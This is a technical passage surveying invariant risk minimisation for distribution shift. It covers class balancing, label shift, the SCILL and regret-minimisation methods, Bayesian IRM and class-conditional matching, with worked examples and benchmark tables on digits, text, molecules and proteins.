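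The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) explains that a classifier can satisfy both sufficiency and separation only if it is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, which is the share of positive outcomes. This follows from the formula for the odds. Separation makes the likelihood ratios the same in every group, so different base rates lead to different final odds, unless the classifier never errs and the ratios are therefore zero or infinite. Balancing the classes makes the base rates equal, so a feature whose distribution within each class is the same in every domain can meet the invariance condition without predicting the class perfectly.

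*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) gives a related result for methods that match the distribution of representations between two domains. If the class proportions differ between the domains and the representation's within-class distributions are linearly independent (with two classes, this means they differ), the representation's distribution cannot match across domains both overall and within each class. Matching it within each class still leaves the joint distribution of representation and label different, because the class proportions differ. Reweighting the classes removes this difference.

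All of this assumes that the useful feature is stable within each class. A symptom such as the shadow on the lung would be, but a cause of the disease may not be. Suppose 30% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have a disease at each of two clinics, but 80% of patients smoke at the first clinic and 20% at the second. The disease then affects 25% of patients at the first clinic and 10% at the second.

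Before balancing, smoking meets the invariance condition, since a smoker has a 30% chance of illness at either clinic. If we balance the classes by weighting patients so that half at each clinic are ill, 56% of the weighted smokers are ill at the first clinic and 79% at the second. Balancing makes this stable feature look unstable, so IRM would penalise it.

Huh and Baidya's analysis covers features that the label produces, but it covers features that produce the label only if the class proportions are the same in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues had features that produce the label in mind. In their theory, a predictor is invariant across all permissible domains exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the label. Class proportions can be unequal because those causes are unequal, as with the smokers, and balancing the classes would then distort the relation that IRM is meant to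 find.

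## Label-balanced groups: patched digits and sentence pairs

Chen and colleagues derive two conditions for an invariance penalty to remove a spurious feature, one of which is equal class proportions. They tested both conditions on coloured digits and on sentence pairs. Balancing the classes did not fix a method that failed the other condition. Removing the balancing step from a method that worked reduced its performance to about that of ordinary training.

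Their training data have no domain labels. A method such as EIIL, from Creager and colleagues, first divides the data into groups, which IRM then treats as domains. The division may depend on the spurious feature and the label, but not on the useful feature.

### Label balance and falsity exposure

Label balance requires the ratio of any two classes to be the same in every group that contains both. Balancing classes within each domain achieves this when the groups are domains.

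Falsity exposure requires that no spurious feature predict the label equally well in all groups. Let S be everything spurious in the input, and let h(S) be any feature computed from it. If

P(Y | h(S), g) = P(Y | h(S), g′) for all groups g and g′,

then h(S) must carry no information about the label, so that P(Y | h(S)) = P(Y). Balanced CMNIST+ meets label balance but fails falsity exposure, because whether an image is red predicts the class equally well in both domains.

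Chen and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary, assuming that the useful feature U and the spurious feature S are independent once the label is known. In a digit dataset, this means that among images of one class, the shape gives no clue to the colour. It follows that

P(Y | U, h(S), g) ∝ P(Y | U) × P(Y | h(S), g) / P(Y)

If falsity exposure fails, some informative h(S) makes the right-hand side the same in every group. Together, U and h(S) then meet the invariance condition and predict the label better than U alone. The best solution therefore uses h(S), and it makes wrong predictions when the relation between S and the label changes.

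Label balance is necessary for the same reason that sufficiency and separation conflict when base rates differ. Within each class, a predictor that ignores the spurious feature has the same output distribution in every group. If the class odds differ between groups, this predictor therefore breaks the invariance condition unless it makes no errors.

This necessity result does not hold for every set of given domains. At the two clinics, smoking met the invariance condition despite unequal rates of illness, because the clinics differed in how many patients smoked. Groups that depend only on the spurious feature and the label cannot differ in this way. To apply the result to real hospitals, one would first have to know that the useful feature has the same distribution within each class at every hospital.

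### Patched digits

To test the conditions, Chen and colleagues built PC-MNIST (Patched-Colored MNIST), a digit dataset with two spurious features. The labels follow the same rule as in Colored MNIST, and a quarter of them are then flipped. Each image has one of two colours, which matches the resulting label 90% of the time, and a small black patch in one of two corners, which matches it 70% of the time. In the test set, colour and patch each match the label only half the time, so a network that relies on either scores 50%, and one that relies on shape scores 75%.

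If EIIL's reference classifier uses both colour and patch, it always follows the colour because colour is the stronger clue. The ideal EIIL division therefore separates the images by whether their colour matches the label. Both groups have equal class proportions, and each colour indicates opposite labels in the two groups. But the patch still matches the label 70% of the time in each group, so the division fails falsity exposure.

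When there is a single two-valued spurious feature and the classes are equal, as in Colored MNIST, the same division meets both conditions, so tests of EIIL on Colored MNIST could not reveal this problem.

### The SCILL method

Chen and colleagues propose a method called SCILL (Spurious-Correlation-Strata Invariant Learning with Label-balancing). It has four steps:

1. Train a reference model that predicts the label from the spurious features, and start with all training examples in one group.
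2. Within a group, compare the reference model's outputs for the two classes using a t-test. If the t-statistic exceeds a threshold, split the group at the median output. Repeat until no group exceeds the threshold.
3. Weight the examples as in per-domain class balancing, with the groups in place of domains.
4. Train a new network on the weighted examples with an invariance penalty across the groups.

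The splitting step is meant to produce groups in which the reference model's output no longer predicts the label. If it succeeds, the spurious features carry no information about the label inside any group, which is enough for falsity exposure. The weights then balance the labels. Chen and colleagues prove that the optimal network ignores the spurious features if the reference model is ideal and uses only those features.

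On PC-MNIST, an ideal reference model would give four groups, one for each combination of colour and patch. Their class proportions follow from the 90% and 70% agreement rates:

| Colour suggests | Patch suggests | Share of images | Class 1 before weighting | Class 1 after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | Class 1 | 33% | 95.5% | 50% |
| Class 1 | Class 0 | 17% | 79.4% | 50% |
| Class 0 | Class 1 | 17% | 20.6% | 50% |
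| Class 0 | Class 0 | 33% | 4.5% | 50% |

Without the weights, these groups have the same problem as the two hospitals, because colour and patch together identify the group. A network that predicted the label from the group would have no IRMv1 penalty and score 90% on the training distribution and 50% on the test set. Adding shape would not change any of its decisions, since shape multiplies the odds by only 3 and the group's odds are always larger than that.

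### Results on PC-MNIST

The choice of trained network matters a great deal here, and Chen and colleagues report three selection rules. The in-distribution rule keeps the network with the best accuracy on held-out data that resemble the training set. The oracle rule uses held-out data that resemble the test set, which are not available in practice. The third rule, training environments validation (TEV), needs no test data. It assigns each held-out training example to the inferred group with the nearest average reference output and gives it that group's class weight.

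Test accuracies with the IRM penalty were as follows:

| Method | In-distribution | Oracle | TEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.64% | 54.53% | – |
| EIIL | 50.63% | 63.63% | 50.99% |
| SCILL | 62.49% | 67.46% | 67.46% |
| SCILL without reweighting | 50.95% | 53.51% | 50.85% |
| EIIL's ideal division | 50.67% | 63.85% | 50.67% |
| SCILL with a true spurious predictor | 61.12% | 70.19% | 70.91% |

The EIIL groups were already nearly balanced, with class ratios of 1:1.03 and 1:1.04, yet EIIL did no better than ERM under the in-distribution rule, so balanced groups are not sufficient. They were of some use, since EIIL beat ERM by 9 points under the oracle rule, but finding the better network required data from the test distribution.

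The in-distribution rule especially disadvantages an invariance method, because a network that uses colour scores 90% on the validation data and one that uses shape scores 75%. Chen and colleagues also switched the penalty on only after 100 to 700 of the 800 training epochs and measured accuracy every 60 epochs. If the rule could choose among all these checkpoints, it would tend to pick a network from before the penalty took effect.

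They attribute the gap between EIIL and SCILL to falsity exposure. To rule out errors in the reference model, they also compared EIIL's ideal division with groups based on a true spurious predictor, and the gap under the oracle rule was still 6 points. This suggests that the condition matters, but the patch cannot account for the whole gap. The patch multiplies or divides the odds by 2.3 and the shape does so by 3, so a network using the best combination of the two would still classify every image by its shape and score 75% on both the training distribution and the test set. The network trained on the ideal division scored 80.1% on the training distribution, which is impossible without using colour. The penalty had therefore not fully removed colour, even though its meaning differed between the groups.

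The evidence for label balance is clearer, and it shows that balancing is necessary for these groups. Removing the weights from SCILL lowered its accuracy by 12 to 17 points, depending on the selection rule. Under the in-distribution rule, the unweighted network scored 90.27% on the validation data and 50.95% on the test set, almost exactly the 90% and 50% expected of a network that infers the group from colour and patch.

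In another test, Chen and colleagues kept the weights but made them wrong by dividing the estimated share of class 0 by 1.2, 1.5 or 2 before computing them. With the true spurious predictor, oracle accuracy fell from 70.19% to 65.44%, 61.27% and 59.44%. It is uncertain how far this test violates label balance. If they changed only the weights of class 0, its odds would rise by the same factor in every group, and the groups would still have equal class proportions. If they also recalculated the share of class 1 as the remainder, the proportions would differ between groups, as they intended.

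The need for balancing also depends on the penalty. Chen and colleagues repeated the unweighted runs with a penalty called PGI, which compares the network's average predictions between groups separately for each class. Under the oracle rule, the PGI networks scored 66.82% without the weights and 67.26% with them. A small difference would be expected, because class proportions do not affect a comparison made within each class. But under the other two rules, the unweighted PGI networks fell back to about 51%.

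SCILL is fairly robust to the threshold for splitting groups. Thresholds of 10, 15 and 20 gave 9, 7 and 6 groups respectively, with similar test accuracies. A threshold of 5 gave 15 groups, and its test accuracy was lower, at 55.5% under the in-distribution rule and 58.8% under the oracle rule.

### Results on sentence pairs

The other experiment uses real text. The task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Chen and colleagues trained a BERT language model on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 such pairs. When two sentences in MNLI share many words, the first often implies the second, so a network can use word overlap as a shortcut. They tested the model on HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs built so that this shortcut no longer works.

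Their reference model was given only simple features of this kind, including whether every word of the second sentence appears in the first. EIIL's groups were far from balanced on this dataset. One group had 2.87 examples of one class for each example of another, and in the other group this ratio was 0.17. Chen and colleagues could therefore add class balancing to EIIL as well as remove it from SCILL.

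| Method, with the IRM penalty | In-distribution | Oracle | TEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.88% | 64.88% | – |
| EIIL | 65.35% | 66.42% | 65.35% |
| EIIL with balanced labels | 63.90% | 63.90% | 61.33% |
| SCILL | 69.11% | 68.72% | 69.82% |
| SCILL without reweighting | 64.30% | 65.93% | 65.63% |

The EIIL runs with balanced labels are the closest parallel to the balanced runs by Guo and colleagues. In both cases, IRM trains on groups with uneven classes and then on the same groups with the classes balanced, and balancing does not improve the results. The 1.5-point drop under the in-distribution rule is small given the reported spreads of about 1 point each, but the drop under TEV is 4 points.

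SCILL lost 3 to 5 points without its weights, so the pattern from the digits also holds in real text. The effects are smaller, though, and ERM's accuracy had a spread of 3 points. Chen and colleagues do not state how many runs these spreads are based on, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

### What the weights do without the penalty

Besides balancing the classes within each group, SCILL's weights can make the label independent of the spurious features across the whole training set. This happens when the groups are ideal, meaning that the label is independent of the spurious features inside each group, and the weights equalise the class proportions. In the PC-MNIST table above, for example, every combination of colour and patch has half of its weight in each class. Neither feature would then help predict the label in ordinary training on the weighted images.

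The experiments therefore don't show how much the invariance penalty contributes. Chen and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 100 on PC-MNIST but report no run that used the weights without the penalty. For HANS, they quote results from two earlier methods that use the same reference model to adjust the training loss, without groups or an invariance penalty. These scored 69.2% and 69.1% under the in-distribution rule, about the same as SCILL with IRM. Chen and colleagues describe the penalty as a regulariser added on top of the reweighting.

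SCILL also depends on a reference model that has learned the spurious features and little else. If the reference model has partly learned shape, the weights also make the label independent of its shape-based predictions, which removes some of the useful signal. On PC-MNIST, replacing the trained reference model with the true spurious predictor raised accuracy by about 3 points under the oracle and TEV rules. For the sentence pairs, someone had to know in advance that word overlap was the problem and write features to measure it. A hospital that does not know which marks its scanner leaves would find it harder to build a reference model.

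### IRM on text with equal classes

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRMv1 on three text collections with equal class sizes. The tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which topic a news article covered, and whether a film description was for a thriller or a romance.

They created shortcuts in three ways. First, they inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout a text, choosing the word so that it matched the text's label 70% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other. Second, they used a hidden variable that influenced both the label and the inserted word. Third, they selected texts so that an existing property, such as a review's star rating or a text's length, matched the label at different rates. They reversed each shortcut in the test data.

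Test accuracies for ERM and IRM were as follows:

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that follow the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection of texts | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, but its accuracy on data like the training set was 2 to 12 points lower. Its advantage tended to grow with the difference in the shortcut's strength between the training domains, and it behaved like ERM when there was no difference. This fits falsity exposure, since IRM relies on differences between domains to identify a shortcut.

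Grunenwald and colleagues also used a natural correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. They formed ten pairs of professions and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, with equal classes in both. When they reversed the correlation, average accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. The gain varied across pairs, and IRM's accuracy for attorneys and paralegals was still below chance, at 47.1% compared with 8.4% for ERM.

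The gain was much smaller for film reviews in which an actor's name hinted at the sentiment. A weak penalty raised overall accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as strong made the network much less sensitive to the names but lowered its accuracy to 70.4%.

None of this is evidence that IRM works when class proportions differ between domains. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the proportions constant in the film-genre and biography tests. They call a change in class proportions a structural difficulty for IRM when the label produces the features, as they assume it does for film genres.

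The study favours IRM in two other ways. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty strength for the nine main tests by accuracy on the reversed data, much like the oracle rule that raised EIIL's score by 13 points on PC-MNIST. They also froze the language model and trained only a linear layer on top of it. A more flexible network might satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut, as they acknowledge.

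### Natural domains

The inferred groups and the resampled text domains are not natural domains such as hospitals or camera locations. Zech and colleagues balanced pneumonia cases between real hospitals but used ordinary training without an invariance penalty.

IRM itself has shown less benefit on natural domains than on constructed ones. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an evaluation on WILDS, a suite of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, in which IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. They also describe a study in which IRM had limited benefits when the domains were MNLI genres, but did better when the researchers built domains that differed in how common a known bias was.

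These comparisons are between IRM and ordinary training, so they do not show whether uneven classes caused the weak results or whether balancing would improve them. The weak results are consistent with a failure of falsity exposure, since genres that share the same bias would not reveal it, whatever their class proportions.

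## When the input reveals the domain: molecules and proteins

In some data the domain is a property of the input, so any network can infer the domain from the input. Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020) study two such cases, molecules and proteins, in *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains*. They prove that in such cases IRM's constraint allows whatever ordinary training would learn. The proof does not use the class proportions, so balancing the classes cannot make the constraint effective.

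### Scaffolds and protein families

A molecule's scaffold is its core without the side chains. Chemists often test a model on scaffolds that are missing from its training data, because a drug company will use the model on new kinds of molecule. For proteins, the corresponding groups are families and superfamilies, whose members share an evolutionary origin.

A molecule has only one scaffold, so when scaffolds define the domains, the domain is a function of the input, e(x). Hospital X-rays come close to this. Two hospitals could in principle produce identical X-rays, but the network that Zech and colleagues trained could almost always identify the hospital.

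These domains are also very small. One toxicity dataset has about 1,600 scaffolds, and 75% of them contain a single molecule. A domain with one molecule has only one class, so no resampling or weighting can balance it. If every domain had one example, knowing the domain would be the same as knowing the input. The invariance condition would then require the representation to keep all the information the input contains about the label, including information from spurious features.

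### Why ordinary training already passes

Proposition 3 of the paper concerns label-preserving representations, which keep all the information about the label that the input contains:

P(Y | Φ(x)) = P(Y | x, e)

Since x determines e, the right-hand side is simply P(Y | x). The proof has three steps:

1. For each value of Φ(x), let the classifier w* make the prediction with the lowest expected loss. With cross-entropy, this is the probability P(Y | Φ(x)).
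2. No classifier can do better on an input x than one that knows P(Y | x). Because Φ is label-preserving, w* has this knowledge for every input.
3. The risk in a domain is the average expected loss over the inputs in that domain. Since w* has the lowest possible loss on each input, it also has the lowest possible risk in each domain.

The same classifier is therefore optimal in every domain, as IRM requires. It also minimises the loss on the pooled data, so ERM would select it too. These conclusions hold if w can be any function of the representation and there is enough data to learn the true probabilities.

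None of these steps uses the class proportions P(Y | e), so the proof still applies after balancing. Balancing changes P(Y | x) by multiplying the odds of each class by a factor that depends on the domain. But the domain is a function of x, so the balanced probabilities are too. The complete input is always label-preserving, although balancing may change which compressed representations are.

This is why IRM allowed a network to combine the colour with the domain mark in the balanced two-colour images.

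In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the same image can occur in both training domains. An image whose shape suggests class 1 and whose colour suggests class 0 has a 43% chance of being class 1 in the domain where colour matches the label 80% of the time, and a 25% chance in the other. No single prediction from shape and colour is best in both domains, so IRM's objective discourages using colour.

### Domains that differ by a translation

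Jin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two domains that differ only by a shift in one coordinate. Each input has coordinates X₁ and X₂, and the label depends only on whether X₂ is positive. The following points are a small example of this kind, with X₁ shifted by 4 in the second domain:

| Domain | Class 1 | Class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (3, −1) |

A representation that keeps both coordinates satisfies IRM, because the rule "X₂ > 0" correctly classifies every point in both domains. But the rule "0.2·X₁ + X₂ > 0" also classifies all four points correctly, so IRM does not favour the first rule over the second. In a third domain, with X₁ shifted by 10, the class 0 point is (9, −1), and the second rule puts it in class 1.

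### Regret minimisation

To rule out such representations, Jin and colleagues simulate a new domain during training. For each domain e they train two extra classifiers on the current representation. One, w₋ₑ, learns from all the other domains, and the other, wₑ, learns from e alone. The regret is the difference between their losses on e:

regretᵉ(Φ) = Rᵉ(w₋ₑ∘Φ) − Rᵉ(wₑ∘Φ)

It cannot be negative, because wₑ is the best classifier for that domain. The training objective adds the regrets to the ordinary loss:

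minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ Σₑ regretᵉ(Φ)

IRM also compares a shared classifier with the best one for each domain, but unlike w₋ₑ, its shared classifier has already been trained on that domain.

In the translated example, nothing in domain 1 makes a classifier trained there ignore X₁. The line that separates the two points with the widest margin gives the rule X₁ + X₂ > 0. In domain 2 this rule puts (3, −1) in class 1, so it misclassifies half the points, whereas a classifier trained on domain 2 makes no errors. A representation that keeps both coordinates therefore has positive regret, while one that keeps only X₂ has none, because any threshold on X₂ that separates the classes in one domain also separates them in the other.

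Jin and colleagues prove that regret minimisation is at least as strict as IRM when there are two domains and both methods reach the same lowest loss. They do not extend the proof to more domains. Their formal constraint requires every classifier that is optimal on the other domains to be optimal on domain e, but they test only one such classifier during training.

Regret minimisation does not make class balancing unnecessary. In the two-hospital example, regret is the extra cross-entropy loss per patient when a classifier trained at hospital A is used at hospital B. Suppose the representation contains only the hospital, and the classifier gives B's patients the probability of illness it learned at A.

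| Representation | Regret before balancing | Regret after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 1.76 | 0 |
| Lung shadow only | 1.42 | 0 |

Before balancing, the shadow has almost as much regret as the hospital, because illness is much more common at A. After balancing, neither has any regret, and training favours the shadow because it alone still predicts illness. The two remedies could therefore complement each other, but Jin and colleagues did not test them together.

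### Results on molecules and proteins

Because most scaffolds have too few molecules to hold out, Jin and colleagues also developed a structured version of the method. It trains a second classifier to recognise the scaffold from the representation, then shifts each representation in the direction that makes the scaffold harder to recognise. This version also computes the regret on these shifted examples, which w₋ₑ has not seen in training.

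The largest experiment used QM9, a set of 134,000 small molecules with 12 numerical properties to predict. The networks were trained on molecules with up to 7 atoms and tested on molecules with 9. Plain regret minimisation and IRM split the training molecules into two domains, those with exactly 7 atoms and those with fewer. The structured version used the scaffolds as domains, as did its closest competitor, CrossGrad, an earlier method that adds training examples shifted in a direction that changes their apparent domain.

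The averages below come from the published errors for each property. The last column leaves out R2, a measure of how far a molecule's electrons spread, because its errors are much larger than those for the other properties.

| Method | Mean absolute error, 12 properties | Without R2 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.2 | 26.0 |
| IRM | 55.0 | 26.5 |
| CrossGrad | 52.3 | 25.1 |
| Regret minimisation | 48.8 | 23.3 |
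| Structured regret minimisation | 41.7 | 20.0 |

IRM had a larger error than ERM on nine of the twelve properties, which fits the claim that its constraint is of little use here. The structured version's average error was a fifth lower than that of CrossGrad, the best baseline. But the average mixes different units, and four energies account for most of it once R2 is excluded. On four other properties, the structured version did slightly worse than ERM.

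QM9 has no classes, so it cannot be used to test class balancing. The classification tasks were toxicity (Tox21), activity against HIV, and passage through the blood-brain barrier, with the largest scaffolds held out for testing. Plain regret minimisation did about as well as the other methods that used two domains. The structured version improved on all three tasks in the scaffold comparison, with an AUC of 0.735 on the HIV data, compared with 0.644.

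Both versions beat the baselines on two protein tasks. In one, a network predicted the structural class of proteins from unseen superfamilies, and the best accuracy rose from 22.3% to 23.8%. The gain is about 11 of the 718 test proteins, so chance could explain it. In the other, the rank correlation between predicted and measured stability rose from 0.770 to 0.793. Jin and colleagues did not vary or balance the class proportions in any of these experiments.

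### What regret minimisation cannot exclude

A classifier that uses a spurious feature has zero regret if the feature's relation to the label is the same in every training domain. In balanced CMNIST+, whether an image is red is such a feature. A classifier trained on this feature in either domain is therefore optimal in the other, so regret minimisation allows the colour rule, as IRM does. Regret minimisation can penalise representations that identify the domain, which Guo and colleagues blamed for the original failure, but not the colour shortcut that remains after balancing.

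The method can also fail if the network memorises its training labels. The classifier w₋ₑ is trained without domain e, but the representation it uses is trained on every domain. If the representation outputs the memorised label of each training example, a classifier that learned to copy this output on the other domains will make no errors on e. The regret is then zero, even though the network may have learned nothing useful for new data.

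### Networks that fit every training domain

*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Lin, Dong and colleagues, proves that IRM has the same weakness. A loss cannot be negative, so if a network has zero loss in every training domain, no other classifier can do better in any of them, and the network satisfies IRM's original constraint. The IRMv1 penalty is also zero, because the gradient of the loss is zero at its minimum. This holds whatever features the network uses and whatever the class proportions are.

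Lin and colleagues measured the penalty during training on Colored MNIST without adding it to the loss. It rose at first, as the network learned colour, and then fell to zero as the network memorised the images. At that point, changing the colour still changed the predictions for 60% to 70% of the test images. The penalty reached zero sooner in wider networks and with fewer training images.

They then trained with the penalty on different numbers of images:

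| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.80% | 13.58% | 18.20% | 21.04% |
| IRMv1 | 67.45% | 58.67% | 35.60% | 26.19% |
| Bayesian IRM | 69.97% | 67.02% | 66.40% | 60.01% |
| ERM without the spurious colour | 72.45% | 69.45% | 66.99% | 64.15% |

The classes in Colored MNIST are already balanced in each domain, so balancing does not prevent this failure. With 10,000 images and no weight decay (a standard method for limiting overfitting), IRMv1 reached 95.2% accuracy on the training set and 21.8% on the test set. The best rule based on colour and shape is right for only 85% of the training images, so the network must have memorised many of the noisy labels. Stronger weight decay and early stopping raised test accuracy to 50.7% at most, about as good as guessing.

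Bayesian IRM, the proposed remedy, replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. Given a representation, it estimates one distribution from all the domains together and a separate one from each domain alone. The penalty measures how much better each domain's own distribution fits that domain's data than the shared distribution does. When data are limited, each distribution covers many plausible classifiers, so the penalty depends less on any single classifier that happens to fit every example.

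The improvement was smaller on a harder task that paired photographs of objects with digits as the spurious feature. Bayesian IRM reached 59.3% and IRMv1 51.3%, while a network trained without the spurious feature reached 83.7%.

### Training domains that are too similar

A network does not need to reach zero loss for the penalty to become weak. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the training risks add up to at most δ, then in every training domain

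[slope of the risk]² ≤ 2Lδ

where L limits how quickly the slope can change as w changes. The reason is that a suitable change in w would lower the risk by at least slope²/2L, and the risk cannot fall below zero. If the training domains are so similar that a spurious feature gives a low loss in all of them, the penalty for using it must also be small.

In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, similarity between domains weakens the penalty even when the loss is not small. With colour agreement of 80% and 90%, a predictor that outputs 0.7 times the colour bit has a slope of 0.07 in one domain and −0.07 in the other. With 89% and 90%, a predictor that outputs 0.79 times the colour bit has slopes of about 0.008 and −0.008. The squared slopes are almost 80 times smaller, so the penalty weight would have to be larger by the same factor to have the same effect.

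Yoshida and Slavakis tested this on a synthetic regression task with five stable features and five spurious ones, whose noise differed between two training domains. As they made the noise levels more similar, IRMv1's error on the spurious weights (their average squared distance from zero) rose from 0.205 to 0.686.

Their remedy extrapolates from the training domains, for example by adding 1.5 times one domain's penalty and subtracting half of the other's to imitate a domain more extreme than either. One version uses the worst such combination, and the other penalises the variance of the penalties between domains. The worst-case version had lower errors than IRMv1 at every noise setting, but its error on the spurious weights still rose to 0.564 when the domains were most similar.

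On Colored MNIST, the variance version raised IRMv1's accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and drawings, it raised accuracy only from 75.5% to 75.9%, below ERM's 76.7%.

*Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) reports further evidence from Colored MNIST. When colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time in one training domain and 50% in the other, IRM scored 57.4% in the reversed test domain. When the rates were 10% and 20%, IRM scored 15.2% and ERM scored 28.3%.

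Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the original Colored MNIST also used rates of 10% and 20%, and Arjovsky and colleagues reported 66.9% for IRM on it. Moving the second domain to 50% also makes colour less useful overall, since it then matches the label for only 70% of the training images, compared with 75% for shape. Even ERM therefore gains less from using colour, and its score accordingly rose to 49.5%.

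### Measuring how well the input predicts the domain

Jin and colleagues see a problem for IRM when the domain can be read from the input. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead require that the domain be predictable from the input to some extent. They work with tables of industrial sensor data and penalise the variance of the risk across domains rather than using IRMv1. Before relying on this penalty, they check how much the input columns reveal about the domain.

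Cao and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is 0 if the variables are independent, and 0.69 nats if one variable identifies which of two equally common domains an example came from. They require at least one input column to share at least 0.05 nats with the domain, and regard the penalty as inoperative below that. Their four datasets scored between 0.40 and 0.63 nats.

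This threshold is not a general requirement for invariance penalties. In Colored MNIST, colour and shape together have only about 0.001 nats of mutual information with the domain, yet IRMv1 and a penalty on the variance of the risks both work well there with enough data. The variance penalty reached 69.1% in the experiments by Lin and colleagues.

The test also has no upper limit, so it would accept scaffolds, for which IRM's constraint excludes nothing. Cao and colleagues created one dataset's domains by clustering the inputs, so the domain is a function of the input. Their own penalty can still be useful in that case despite Proposition 3, because a classifier that is optimal in every domain can still have a higher risk in some domains than in others. On simulated engine data, the penalty reduced the prediction error from 111.5 to 107.6 in single runs, though the average over five runs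 at the same setting was 108.7.

Cao and colleagues also measure the mutual information between the domain and the label, which per-domain class balancing would reduce to zero. It was 0.13 nats for a gas-sensor dataset, so the class proportions differed between domains. They then subtract from this value the mutual information between the domain and an ordinary network's predictions. They take a result near or below zero as a sign that the domain provides no shortcut to the label.

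The two-hospital example would pass this check even if the network used only the hospital. The hospital has 0.37 nats of mutual information with the illness and 0.69 nats with such a network's predictions, a difference of about −0.33.

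## Matching representations within each class

A network that relies on domain identity represents an ill patient at hospital A differently from an ill patient at hospital B. Class-conditional matching penalises this difference. It pushes examples of the same class towards the same distribution of representations in every domain:

P(Φ(X) | Y, e) = P(Φ(X) | Y) for every training domain e

After rejecting class balancing, Guo and colleagues propose adding this condition to IRM. They test it on the two representations that always meet the invariance condition. A representation that predicts the label perfectly also meets the new condition, because it takes a single value within each class, whatever the domain. Domain identity does not meet it, because its value in one domain never occurs in the other.

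Matching also rules out the shortcut in the balanced two-colour dataset, where a network could combine the colour with a mark that identified the domain. The mark violates the matching condition, and so does the colour, since 90% of the class 1 images are green in the first domain and 10% in the second.

### Two ways to match

The training loss has the IRMv1 loss of each domain plus a matching penalty:

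minimise over Φ: Σₑ (IRMv1 loss in e) + β · Σ_y Σ_{e≠e′} D( P(Φ(X) | y, e), P(Φ(X) | y, e′) )

D measures how far apart two distributions are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Guo and colleagues try two measures.

The first, used in IRM-MMD, is the maximum mean discrepancy. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two representations are. For each class, the method adds the average similarity between examples within one domain to the average within the other, then subtracts twice the average similarity across the two domains. If the distributions are the same, examples are on average as similar across domains as within them, and the expected result is zero.

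The second version, IRM-ACDM, trains another network, the discriminator, to predict an example's domain from its representation and class. At the same time, the main network learns representations that make this prediction harder. Representations within a class match across domains when the discriminator can predict no better than it would from each domain's share of that class.

Guo and colleagues apply both penalties to the second-to-last layer of LeNet-5. They train the discriminator for 10 steps in each iteration and search over powers of ten from 1 to 100,000 for β, alongside the settings for IRM.

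### Results on CMNIST+

Test accuracies at the three strongest correlations were as follows:

| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM with adversarial matching | 70.15% | 63.91% | 49.28% |
| IRM with MMD matching | 67.08% | 58.47% | 49.02% |
| IRM | 58.00% | 50.58% | 49.29% |
| Adversarial matching alone | 30.41% | 29.48% | 25.53% |
| MMD matching alone | 23.04% | 25.22% | 24.22% |
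| ERM | 30.16% | 27.83% | 24.61% |

Adversarial matching adds 12 to 13 points to IRM at the first two values of ρ, and at ρ = 0.8 the combination comes within 3 points of the network trained on grayscale images. At ρ = 0.9, IRM scores about the same as random guessing, with either version of matching or without it. Matching without the IRM penalty never beats ordinary training by 2 points or more.

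The size of the gain depends on the baseline, because Guo and colleagues report two sets of scores for plain IRM on this dataset. The other set is 11 to 13 points lower. Its score at ρ = 0.9 is 36.31%, which would make the gain from adversarial matching 13 points even at that setting. A wider search over when to switch on the IRM penalty may explain the difference, since one description of the training lists starting points of at most 600 steps and another also includes 800 and 1,000. The higher scores also make IRM's failure look less severe, since they are close to or above chance.

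### Why matching needs balanced classes

By Bayes' rule, the odds of class 1 at a representation value are the domain's class odds times the likelihood ratio. Balancing makes the class odds the same in every domain, and matching makes the likelihood ratio the same, so together they ensure the invariance condition. With matching alone, different class proportions still make the odds of class 1 differ between domains. In unbalanced CMNIST+, the class odds are 9 in one domain and 1/9 in the other, so the odds of class 1 at any value of a matched representation differ by a factor of 81.

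The exception is a representation that separates the classes perfectly. Guo and colleagues use this case to argue that matching and IRM are compatible. In CMNIST+, the digit's shape can't separate the classes perfectly because some labels are flipped, so on the unbalanced data shape can satisfy the matching condition but not the original form of IRM.

Guo and colleagues probably trained the matching runs on the original class proportions of 90% and 10%. They do not say that they balanced the classes in these runs, their appendix does not list balancing among the settings they searched, and they treat IRM with balanced classes as a separate method with its own name. Whether they balanced the classes matters less for IRMv1, which does not penalise a suitably scaled shape predictor at any class proportions.

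*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* gives a bound that separates the two requirements. It compares the risk in a reweighted training domain with the risk in a new domain, for any loss between 0 and M:

difference in risk ≤ 2M × (difference in class proportions + average difference in representations within a class)

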